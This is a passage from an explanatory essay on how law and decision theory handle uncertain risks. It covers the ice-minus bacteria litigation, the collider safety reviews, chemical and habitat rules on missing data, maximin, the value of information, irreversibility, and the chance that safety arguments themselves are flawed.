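The microbe in the earlier example has a real predecessor. Frost damages crops partly because common bacteria on the leaves carry a protein that helps ice form. Researchers at the University of California deleted the gene for this protein and planned to spray the altered bacteria on a small plot of potatoes, where they might crowd out the natural kind. In 1983, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which oversaw federally funded genetic research, approved the test, which would have been the first planned outdoor release of genetically engineered bacteria.

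Nobody had tested how far the bacteria would spread in the open or what they would do there. Some critics worried about effects on rainfall, because natural ice-forming bacteria may help rain form in clouds. An expert committee had reviewed the proposal for NIH, but NIH had prepared neither an EIS nor an adequate environmental assessment (EA).

The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued. The trial court objected to the experiment and to NIH's wider handling of releases. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), the court found that NIH had changed its rules to allow releases and begun approving them ad hoc, without the necessary environmental review.

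In February 1985 the appeals court agreed that NIH had not properly assessed whether the potato test needed an EIS, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). Judge Wright, who had decided the breeder case, wrote the opinion. NIH had predicted that few bacteria would leave the plot and survive, but it had not seriously considered what those few might do. The court kept the potato test on hold but lifted the trial judge's wider ban on NIH approvals. It did not say that the test was dangerous or that NIH had to write an EIS, and a careful EA might have been enough.

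The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then took over much of the work, because bacteria that protect crops from frost can count as a pesticide. In March 1986 a court upheld the EPA's permit for a test of altered bacteria, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). In April 1987 a company sprayed its version on strawberries in California, and the university sprayed its potatoes a few days later. Monitoring found little spread beyond the plots and no sign of harm, but the product never reached the market.

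The potato test therefore took place almost four years after NIH approved it, and the delay probably prevented no damage. But NIH couldn't have known that in 1983, and it could have avoided much of the delay by writing a proper assessment at the start. The small field test was also the best available source of the missing facts. Laboratory work can suggest how a microbe will behave outdoors, but someone eventually has to release it to find out. A review can keep that first release small and make sure someone monitors it.

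### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that the collisions might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. They also worried that the collisions might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would destroy everything in it.

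Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to examine these possibilities. They had no accident record to study and couldn't run an experiment that risked destroying the Earth, so they looked for natural experiments. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years, sometimes with more energy than the collider would produce, without destroying it. The physicists concluded that the collider was safe, and it began operating in 2000.

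CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, used similar reasoning for its much more powerful Large Hadron Collider. A panel it appointed reported in 2008 that the machine would produce nothing that cosmic-ray collisions had not already produced over billions of years, according to *Suit to halt big collider in Europe* (2008).

The simple version of the cosmic-ray argument has a gap. Anything a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Earth keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through, whereas two beams that meet head-on in a collider could leave something almost at rest, which the Earth's gravity might then hold. CERN's physicists therefore also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast-moving black holes of the worrying kind. These stars have survived for a very long time, which is evidence that such black holes either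 don't form or do no harm. Even a careful argument like this can contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake may well be larger than the tiny probability of disaster the argument yields.

Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer who had also challenged the Brookhaven collider, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish writer, sued in Hawaii in March 2008 over the Large Hadron Collider. They named CERN and several American bodies as defendants and relied on both NEPA and the European precautionary principle, as Conflict of Laws reports. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (D. Haw. 2008), Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the claims against the federal agencies. She ruled that the United States' contribution of $531 million, less than 7 percent of the project's roughly $8 billion cost, was too small to make the collider a "major Federal action".

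Wagner lost his appeal in 2010. According to *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010), the Ninth Circuit found that he had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and that the American government did not control the collider. An American EIS would not have stopped CERN from running it. Neither court needed to decide whether the physicists were right, which was sensible given how little control the United States had. But requiring a credible threat creates the same difficulty for unstudied hazards as CEQ's 1986 standard of credible evidence.

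The Large Hadron Collider had run for nine days when an accident shut it down in September 2008, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009). A faulty electrical connection between two magnets caused the accident. Engineers repaired the collider, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. They have found no black holes or strangelets there.

### Did the reviews change the decisions?

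The bacteria case is the only one in which a court delayed a project for long, and that project still went ahead. The Navy built its transmitters, the NRC kept its zero-release assumption, and both colliders started. The breeder was cancelled, but high costs, cheap uranium and fears about the spread of plutonium explain that at least as well as the EIS does.

Review had more influence on design. For instance, the Navy adopted the Academy's recommendations for keeping its electromagnetic fields low. Lawsuits are also a poor sample of all reviews, because an agency that drops a bad idea after studying it rarely ends up in court.

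The timing problem took a different form in each case. The potato test was the easiest to review in time, since nobody had released the bacteria and a short delay cost little compared with delaying a reactor programme. Brookhaven's physicists did their review when the collider was nearly ready to run. If they had found a real danger, the government would have had to abandon a machine it had already paid for. The NRC had less excuse, because it was licensing reactors before anyone had a place to put their waste. Each new licence made it more awkward to admit that the storage problem might be hard to solve.

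The sponsors also did or paid for most of the research. Wright quoted a commentator who complained that "small closed circles of experts who have a vested interest" were judging which risks the public should accept. This is hard to avoid entirely because few people outside the AEC understood sodium-cooled breeders, and few outside physics can assess the risk from strangelets. Outsiders in these cases mostly contributed questions, such as how much waste hundreds of breeders would produce in total.

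Sponsored research doesn't always favour the sponsor. The Navy paid for the monkey experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that suggested biological windows, and for work that found changes in slime mould exposed to ELF waves. Judge Crabb faulted the Navy for deciding to go ahead in 1981 without reviewing the science that had appeared since its last EIS, including studies it had paid for itself.

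## How do other laws treat missing data?

NEPA lets an agency approve a project despite gaps in its knowledge, as long as it discloses them. Under some other laws, a missing study can keep a chemical off the market or a fishing boat in port. Under others, it leads to a test order, a paragraph disclosing the gap, a monitoring plan, or an assumption about what the study would have found.

### Chemicals and the first test

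The EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies to supply the data. Under Article 5, *No data, no market*, substances that require registration "shall not be manufactured in the Community or placed on the market" until a company has registered them. The requirement generally starts at one tonne a year. To register a chemical, a company must collect information on its properties and uses, assess its hazards and send a dossier to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), according to Ireland's Health and Safety Authority. The standard set of data grows with the quantity. A company making two tonnes a year needs mostly basic laboratory results, while one making 2,000 tonnes may need long-term animal studies.

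Basing testing requirements on quantity partly accounts for cost, as CEQ's rule did, because a firm that sells more can usually afford more testing. But a firm can't avoid a required study by showing that it is expensive. It can sometimes use results from a similar chemical instead.

Companies had registered more than 21,000 substances by 2018, the last deadline for chemicals already in use. ECHA accepts a registration dossier once it looks complete and examines only a fraction in depth. In 2018 it found important safety information missing from most of the dossiers it examined, although it had tended to pick ones it suspected had gaps. The EU later raised the share of dossiers that ECHA must check from 5 to 20 percent. Because the detailed check comes after registration, a company can sell a chemical for years with a weak dossier. The European Commission missed its target of proposing a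 revision of REACH by the end of 2025, and Article 5 remained in force in 2026.

In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 originally let a company start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA, unless the agency stepped in. The company had to hand over any test results it had, but it didn't have to run any tests. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made a decision about risk for roughly 20 percent of new chemicals and "dropped" the rest from review, which let them go to market.

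It was even harder for the EPA to require tests of chemicals already on sale. It could do so only by writing a regulation, and it usually had to find first that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. That finding often required the data the EPA was trying to get, according to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*. The Government Accountability Office found that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979.

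Congress rewrote both parts in 2016. Under section 5, the EPA must now make a decision about every new chemical, whereas before it could let one through by taking no action. If the information is "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation" of the health and environmental effects, the EPA must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk.

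But the order doesn't have to require the missing test. The EPA can estimate toxicity from similar molecules and let the company sell the chemical despite the gap, on conditions such as that workers wear respirators and that no factory releases the chemical into a river.

It may also delay the company. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the EPA is falling further behind its statutory deadlines and that its authority to collect fees is due to expire that autumn. The update also reports a backlog of 571 section 5 submissions on 1 June 2026, down slightly from 584 in January. Meanwhile, older chemicals that nobody has tested properly stay on sale, so a slow review can shield them from safer competitors.

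Section 4 of TSCA is supposed to produce new data. Since 2016 the EPA has been able to order tests directly when it needs the results to review a chemical, without first finding a risk. It has used this authority sparingly. In 2024 it projected about 14 test orders a year, but it issued none in 2025, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Its 2021 testing plan for PFAS, the long-lasting compounds in many non-stick and waterproof products, listed 24 candidates for a first phase, but the EPA has issued orders for only a handful.

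Companies can also challenge an order in court. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit threw out an order requiring a bird reproduction study of a solvent, because the EPA had not put enough evidence on the public record to show it needed the study.

In January 2026, Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026* predicted that the EPA would issue few if any further orders until it had reviewed existing studies of 16 chemicals. Companies would probably not have to submit those studies until 2027. Collecting existing studies first saves money and reduces animal testing, but it can't supply data that no study has produced.

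Congress was considering changes to both sections in early 2026. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would reword the "insufficient information" test in section 4 to refer to the quality of the evidence. On its face, this might help the EPA when a company has offered only poor studies. The Senate's draft seems mainly intended to make the review of new chemicals more efficient, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026).

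### Cockles and reasonable doubt

The Waddenzee is a shallow sea on the Dutch coast where oystercatchers and eider ducks feed on shellfish. Boats had long dredged it for cockles, and the Dutch government licensed them again in 1999 and 2000. Two conservation groups objected that the boats damaged the seabed and took the birds' food. Most available studies did not clearly show significant harm.

The site came under the EU's 1992 Habitats Directive. Article 6(3) lets authorities approve a project "only after having ascertained that it will not adversely affect the integrity" of a protected site. The Dutch court asked whether authorities could approve a project if there was no obvious doubt about its safety. The European Court of Justice set a stricter test in *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging* (2004).

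Under the judgment, an authority must assess a project if it can't rule out a significant effect "on the basis of objective information". After the assessment, it may approve the project only if "no reasonable scientific doubt remains" about the absence of harm. An official who still doesn't know whether the boats are starving the ducks must therefore normally refuse the licence.

Although the fishery had operated for many years, the court treated each annual licence as a new project because each involved a fresh assessment. Mechanical cockle fishing in the Waddenzee ended soon afterwards.

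The rule has since had much wider effects. In 2019 the highest Dutch administrative court struck down a national programme that let farms and builders add nitrogen pollution near protected sites on the basis of future reductions that were not certain to happen. The decision delayed about 18,000 projects. Many of them might have done little harm, but builders could not provide the missing certainty on their own.

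There is an exception for projects that have no alternative and serve "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", as long as the government compensates for the damage. A developer can't use this exception to avoid studying the damage. In a 2007 case about ski runs in an Italian national park, the European court held that an authority must know what damage a project would do before it can weigh that damage against the public interest.

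### Admitting the gap, or watching it

The EU's general law on project reviews, the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, is much milder. The developer prepares the report and, under Annex IV, must describe difficulties such as "technical deficiencies or lack of knowledge" and "the main uncertainties involved". This resembles the first of CEQ's four steps from 1986. The authority must ask for more information if it needs it to reach a reasoned conclusion, but the directive doesn't require it to refuse the project if nobody has that information.

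A developer planning a road can therefore admit that its effect on local bats is uncertain and still get permission. If the bats live in a protected site, the Habitats Directive also applies, and the developer can be refused permission because of that uncertainty.

The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty adopted in 2000, covers living modified organisms that cross borders. The United States has not joined it, but its rules would apply if the company with the engineered microbe exported the bacterium to a country that has. Annex III lets the importing country respond to uncertainty by "requesting further information on the specific issues of concern", by managing the risk, or by monitoring the organism after release. The country could ask for the winter survival study, or it could allow a two-hectare trial and test the surrounding soil. If it allowed a full release, monitoring would mostly record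 the damage, because nobody could remove the microbe.

Under Annex III, governments also should not automatically treat a lack of knowledge as a sign of either danger or safety. They can still act without it. In a passage quoted in New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle*, insufficient scientific information "shall not prevent the Party of import" from taking a decision to avoid or minimise harm. If a country misses its 270-day deadline, its silence does not count as consent, whereas the EPA once did the reverse with new chemicals. The importing country can also require the exporter to carry out the risk assessment and pay for it.

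### Whales in Washington, antennas in Sydney

North Atlantic right whales often die from entanglement in fishing rope, and a 2022 estimate put their population at 368. Between 2010 and 2018, investigators traced two entanglement deaths to American gear. They could not trace most entanglements to any country, and most of the whales that died probably sank or drifted away unseen. The National Marine Fisheries Service still had to decide, under the Endangered Species Act, whether the federal lobster fishery was "not likely" to jeopardise the species.

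The Service resolved its doubts in the whales' favour because it believed Congress required this. It attributed half the deaths of unknown origin and half the unseen deaths to American fisheries. It estimated that the lobster and Jonah crab fisheries killed about 46 whales a decade, and admitted that its projections "very likely overestimate" the chance of a declining population.

Lobstermen sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for them in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023). Judge Ginsburg read "likely" as "more likely than not" and held that the Service had to make its best scientific prediction without a presumption for either side. He cited the Supreme Court's rejection of worst-case analysis in the ski-resort case. He wrote that the Service must disregard an effect if it is too uncertain for a reasoned prediction. The court threw out the Service's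 opinion on the two fisheries but left in force a related rule on fishing gear, which Congress had already declared sufficient until the end of 2028.

Ginsburg was right to worry about pessimistic assumptions inside an estimate. If an analyst multiplies five figures and sets each one 50 percent too high, the result is more than seven times the correct value, and a reader may not notice. CEQ's 1978 rule avoided this by keeping the worst case separate. The Service could have done the same by publishing a central estimate of whale deaths next to a pessimistic one.

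Ginsburg's answer for the deepest uncertainty is less convincing. Agencies must ensure that an action is not likely to jeopardise a species, and an agency with no idea of the odds can't ensure that. Disregarding the effect treats it as zero. *Turning Tides*, in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, objects that the decision contradicts what legislators said in 1979 about limited data. Ginsburg rejected that argument because the Service had relied on half a sentence in a conference report, which isn't law. He also pointed out that there are worst cases on the other side, such as permanently closing the fishery and losing thousands of jobs.

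Courts in New South Wales are more willing to count an unresolved doubt against a project. The phone company Telstra wanted to put two antennas on the roof of a club in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb. Some residents feared the radiation, and Hornsby Shire Council refused permission. When Telstra appealed in 2006, Justice Preston explained how the precautionary principle works in planning law.

*Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006) sets out two conditions for applying the principle. There must be a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, and scientists must be uncertain about its nature and scope. If both conditions hold, the burden of proof shifts. The decision-maker assumes that the threat is real, and the developer has to show that it is absent or negligible.

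The burden shifts only if the threat has scientific support, so public fear alone isn't enough. Even after it shifts, the assumed damage is only one factor in the decision, and any precaution must be proportionate. Maddocks, an Australian law firm, reports that two later judges suggested a further condition, that the decision must involve postponing measures to prevent environmental harm.

The Cheltenham residents lost on the first condition. Experts told the court that the antennas "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect", and the emissions met the safety standard. The court granted consent with conditions (UNEP, 2006).

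Preston's test would probably have shifted the burden in the whale case, so the lobstermen would have had to show that their share of the deaths was negligible. Nobody doubts that rope kills right whales or that extinction is irreversible, and the dispute was about how many deaths each fishery caused. The comparison is imperfect because Preston was making the planning decision himself, whereas Ginsburg was reviewing the work of a scientific adviser. Still, Ginsburg's rule and Preston's could lead to opposite results when the same number is missing.

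### Why a firm may prefer not to know

These rules also affect how much anyone tries to find out. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that American law rewarded manufacturers for not testing. Someone who fell ill had to prove that the product was the cause, which is very hard without research. The manufacturer was best placed to do that research, but a bad result would have given the injured person's lawyers their evidence.

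TSCA adds to the problem by requiring companies to report substantial risks to the EPA only when they learn of them. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a penalty of over $10 million after the EPA accused it of withholding information about PFOA, one of the PFAS chemicals. Punishing concealment is fair, but the law had no matching penalty for a company that had never studied its product.

Suppose a new chemical would earn its maker $20 million. A safety test costs $1 million and has a 20 percent chance of revealing a hazard that would end sales. If the company can sell without testing, it expects to make $15 million if it tests and $20 million if it doesn't, leaving aside later lawsuits. Under a "no data, no market" rule, it still expects to make $15 million if it tests, but makes nothing if it doesn't.

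Bradley Karkkainen, another law professor, wanted regulators to use the second kind of rule deliberately. In *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (2006), he recommended "penalty defaults", which are harsh requirements that apply unless a company produces the information to justify gentler ones. Unlike the EPA under the old section 4, the regulator doesn't have to prove a danger before it can ask about one. But a penalty default produces information only if the company can find it, and otherwise acts as a ban.

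REACH and the Habitats Directive come closest to making companies and developers bear the consequences of their own ignorance. But REACH still gives companies a reason to do the cheapest study that ECHA will accept. Section 5 of TSCA is a partial answer, since the EPA can use estimates and conditions in place of data. Section 4 does little unless the EPA issues orders. The EU assessment directive hardly addresses the problem, since a developer may have to move a road if it surveys a wood and finds rare bats, but may only have to write a paragraph if it reports a lack of knowledge. Under the Cartagena Protocol, the exporter's incentive to produce data depends on how firmly the importing country insists on it.

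Ginsburg's rule gives the lobster industry some reason to prefer untraceable rope, since the analysis might leave out deaths of unknown origin. Under the Service's presumption, lobstermen who blamed Canadian gear had good reason to want marked rope that could clear them. The gear rule that the court left in force does require them to mark their ropes. Preston's test has a similar weakness at an earlier stage, because a developer can benefit from leaving a hazard unstudied until somebody else finds evidence of a threat.

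| Law | Who must produce the data | What happens if none come |
|---|---|---|
| REACH | The manufacturer or importer | The company may not make or sell the chemical in the EU, if registration applies |
| TSCA section 5, new chemicals | The company supplies what it has, and the EPA can require more | The EPA must prohibit or limit the chemical |
| TSCA section 4, test orders | The company, once the EPA orders a test | Without an order, an existing chemical can stay on sale |
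| Habitats Directive, Article 6(3) | The authority must be certain, and usually relies on the developer's studies | The authority must refuse, unless the public-interest exception applies |
| Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, Annex IV | The developer | The developer discloses the gap, and the authority may still approve |
| Cartagena Protocol, Annex III | The importing country, which can make the exporter do the assessment | The country may refuse, ask for more, or allow the import with safeguards and monitoring |
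| Endangered Species Act after *Maine Lobstermen* | The federal agencies, from the best available data | The Service disregards an effect it can't reasonably predict |
| New South Wales planning law after *Telstra* | The developer, once there is scientific evidence of a serious threat | The decision-maker assumes the threat is real and weighs it with other factors |

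## When does it make sense to plan for the worst case?

An agency can be required to describe the worst case without being required to base its decision on it. CEQ's 1978 rule required the Army Corps of Engineers to describe what the loss of a supertanker might do to Galveston Bay, but the Corps' district engineer could still have approved the port. The best-known rule for deciding by the worst case, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

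Suppose a company must decide whether to release a new product. Releasing it brings a benefit of 100, but if the product is hazardous, it also causes a loss of 10,000. Withholding it gives 0. The worst outcome of release is −9,900, so a company that followed maximin would withhold the product. It would do this whether the chance of a hazard was one in fifty or one in a billion, because maximin ignores probability. CEQ's rule required agencies to indicate how likely the worst case was, but an official who followed maximin would not have used that information.

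### When is maximin reasonable?

The philosopher John Rawls gave maximin its most famous defence in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and he thought maximin suited that choice. He didn't recommend it for everyday use. The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the three conditions that Rawls had in mind:

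- The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have possible outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

In 2006 another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, built a precautionary principle for environmental policy on these conditions. In his example, which Sunstein quotes, option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should take B, since another $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot. If you knew A would almost certainly pay out, you might choose A.

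Gardiner added that the threat must be "realistic", and the Fifth Circuit similarly let the Corps ignore "phantasmagoria". Sunstein finds this puzzling, because anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic must already have some idea of its probability. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply, challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the main environmental cases.

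In the Oregon herbicide dispute, nobody knew how likely the spraying was to cause cancer, and few people would accept cancer in exchange for cheaper timber. If crews could have cleared the brush by hand at a slightly higher cost, maximin would have been a sensible rule for the Bureau of Land Management. But if giving up herbicides would have closed half the sawmills in the county, the case would not have met maximin's condition that the gains given up matter little.

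Sunstein thinks this condition makes the argument nearly trivial. Anyone would pay a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe, but regulators can seldom do it so cheaply. Gardiner thought climate change met the condition because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. Sunstein replies that applying maximin to climate change would mean much higher energy prices and probably more unemployment and poverty. Similarly, he argues that removing the worst cases from artificial intelligence would sacrifice large gains in health and safety.

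Sunstein would look at how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and at what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring either $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin requires a ban, which looks foolish if the country can easily absorb the loss. Sunstein finds the rule most sensible when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and caution doesn't itself cause very large losses.

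Cass Sunstein has become less keen on maximin. In his earlier book *Laws of Fear*, he called it appealing whenever uncertainty is present. In his 2020 article *Maximin*, he calls it generally a bad idea for regulation, though still attractive under some conditions.

### The objections

Ignoring probability can divert money from where it would do more good. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many less severe but still very bad hazards, some of them 90 percent likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend so much on the catastrophes that it has nothing left for the hazards that are very likely to happen.

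Economists have also objected that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, since anyone who follows it would refuse a gamble whose worst outcome is worse than the alternative's, however good the odds. Sunstein rejects this objection when the odds are unknown, because someone who doesn't know the odds can't know that they are refusing a good bet. Milton Friedman and others denied that such ignorance exists, arguing that we can treat people as if they assign a probability to every event. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

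But he accepts that complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can usually give a range, and a range is often enough. In the product example, release is worthwhile on average only if the chance of a hazard is below 1 percent. A company that knew only that the chance was between 2 and 30 percent could withhold the product without agreeing on an exact probability or adopting maximin.

Inaction can have a terrible worst case too. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Banning a genetically modified crop, for example, removes any danger it carries but might deprive very poor people of cheap food. Maximin is less paralyzing, because its followers can compare the two worst outcomes and choose the milder one. It is a bad guide, though, when officials consider the worst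 case for the crop but not for the ban. CEQ's 1978 rule encouraged this mistake by requiring a worst-case analysis only of going ahead.

A milder rule would give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Lara Buchak (2023) argues that a dislike of risk is a better basis for worst-case reasoning than pessimism about unknown odds. She also shows how this dislike can justify giving the worst case more attention without considering it alone. For instance, a cautious company might treat a 0.1 percent chance of a hazard as though it were 0.5 percent. It would still release the product, whereas a company that followed maximin would not.

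### What is a test worth?

The company could also test the product before deciding. The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the decision-maker learns a fact first.

Suppose the chance of a hazard is 2 percent. Releasing the product without testing is worth 100 − (0.02 × 10,000) = −100 on average, so the company withholds it and gets 0. With a perfect test, the company can release the product in the 98 percent of cases where it is safe and withhold it in the rest. That plan is worth 0.98 × 100 = 98 on average, so the company should pay up to 98 for the test. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that information isn't worth buying if it costs more than its expected value.

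Real tests miss some hazards. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of them and never raises a false alarm. The safe products still contribute 98 to the average, but 0.4 percent of the time the company releases a hazardous one and gets −9,900. This lowers the average by 39.6, to 58.4.

If the test catches only half the hazards, the missed ones reduce the value of releasing the product after a pass by 99, to −1. The company would do better to withhold the product whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. A pass does provide some evidence, cutting the chance of a hazard from 2 percent to about 1 percent, but not enough to change the decision.

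The same tests have quite different values if the chance of a hazard is only 0.1 percent. Releasing without testing is then worth 90, so the perfect test adds only 9.9.

| What the company knows | Value of the best plan at a 2% hazard | Value of the best plan at a 0.1% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 (withhold) | 90 (release) |
| Test that catches 50% of hazards | 0 (withhold anyway) | 94.95 |
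| Test that catches 80% | 58.4 | 97.92 |
| Perfect test | 98 | 99.9 |

The weakest test adds no value when the hazard is 2 percent but adds almost 5 when it is 0.1 percent. At the lower hazard, the company would release the product even without the test, so stopping half the disasters is a clear improvement. A perfect test is most valuable at a hazard of 1 percent, where the company otherwise has no preference between the two options.

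CEQ told agencies not to weigh the cost of a study against the severity of the harm. In this example, severity does affect the value of a test, but only up to a point. At a 2 percent chance of a hazard, a perfect test adds 18 if the possible loss is 1,000 and 98 if it is 10,000. It still adds only 98 if the loss is a million, because the company would withhold the untested product at either of the larger losses, and all the test can add is the benefit of releasing a safe product. But a larger loss requires a more accurate test. With a possible loss of a million, the test would have to catch more than 99.5 percent of hazards before a pass could justify release.

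These figures include everyone's losses, but a company that didn't have to pay for the harm would see little reason to test. A strict follower of maximin would also see little reason to test, because the worst outcome of testing is paying for the test and then withholding the product, which is slightly worse than withholding it straight away.

### Why does irreversible harm make waiting more valuable?

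Testing takes time, and delay has drawbacks. Waiting is most likely to be worthwhile when nobody can undo the decision. Economists have studied this since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* examined whether to develop natural land before anyone knows what it is worth.

*Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that an owner can keep or clear for farming. The value of the crops is certain, but the value of the forest will be known only later. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to hold useful genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it now and clearing it later is worth 140 in either case.

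Suppose the odds are even and clearing the forest today is worth 200. Keeping it permanently is worth 190 on average, so an owner who considered only those two options would clear it. But an owner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't, which is worth 230 on average. Economists call the extra 30 quasi-option value, the value of the information an owner gains by delaying.

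Waiting helps only if the clearing is irreversible. If a cleared forest could grow back at once, the owner could clear it today, take the first harvest and restore the forest if it proved valuable. Waiting would also gain nothing if nobody was ever going to learn what the forest was worth. Waiting therefore helps when information is incomplete, but when information is unavailable, it helps only if scientists are likely to obtain that information later.

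Fisher and Hanemann show that someone who ignores the chance to learn will understate the advantage of preserving the land. But if clearing the forest today were worth 250, the owner should still clear it now. The effect may also be small in practice. The OECD cites research on Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but conventional questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries, mattered considerably more.

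Sometimes the only way to get the missing information is to go ahead. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, and Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development. How much development it justifies depends on how much is needed to answer the question. A two-hectare trial of the engineered microbe might reveal nearly as much about its survival as a 500-hectare release, so the agency would have good reason to allow the trial first. But the trial is a low-risk way to learn only if someone can contain the microbe afterwards.

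"Irreversible" also needs care. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. It is more useful to ask how hard it would be to get back something close to what was lost. Fisher (2000), in *Reflections on Irreversibility*, gives the example of a dam. Engineers can dismantle it, but the sediment and landslides behind it may have changed the valley for good, and some people value the original valley because it is authentic.

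Precaution can be irreversible too. A country that builds expensive equipment to cut its greenhouse gas emissions can't recover the money if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. But the gases also stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which favors investing early. In Fisher's model, the case for investing early is stronger if higher emissions make a catastrophe more likely.

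### Why may a tiny calculated risk say little?

So far the probabilities in the product example have been given facts. For a new technology, someone has to calculate them from a theory or a model, and the calculation may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem in one formula:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety study gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe (X) if the study's safety argument is sound (A). Decision-makers need P(X), which also includes the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

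Suppose a study puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so you give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, you think the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the published figure. Lowering the calculated risk further, even to one in a trillion, would still leave the total at about one in a million.

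The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are obvious. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

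The collider reviews are a harder test, because physicists wrote them with great care. One analysis for the Brookhaven collider put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year, but it needed about 30 steps to reach that figure. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong.

The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a paper identifying a gap in its safety case. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula includes a separate probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

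Ord and colleagues admit that this last number is the hardest to estimate, and their conclusion depends heavily on it. If the chance of catastrophe would still be only one in a billion even if the one-in-a-billion study were flawed, the published figure would be about right. The argument is most persuasive when there is a plausible way for the disaster to happen. It doesn't show that people should worry about dropping a pencil, since we have no more reason to think that dropping it would destroy the world than that holding on to it would.

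*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, quoted risks below 10⁻⁴⁰. But if there were even a one in a million chance that the underlying argument was flawed, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it was, the total risk would be one in a trillion, or 10⁻¹². The calculation may still be a good reason for confidence, but 10⁻⁴⁰ is not a sound estimate of the actual risk.

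A claim that harm is impossible is also only as sound as the reasoning behind it. One example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that buried waste would never leak.

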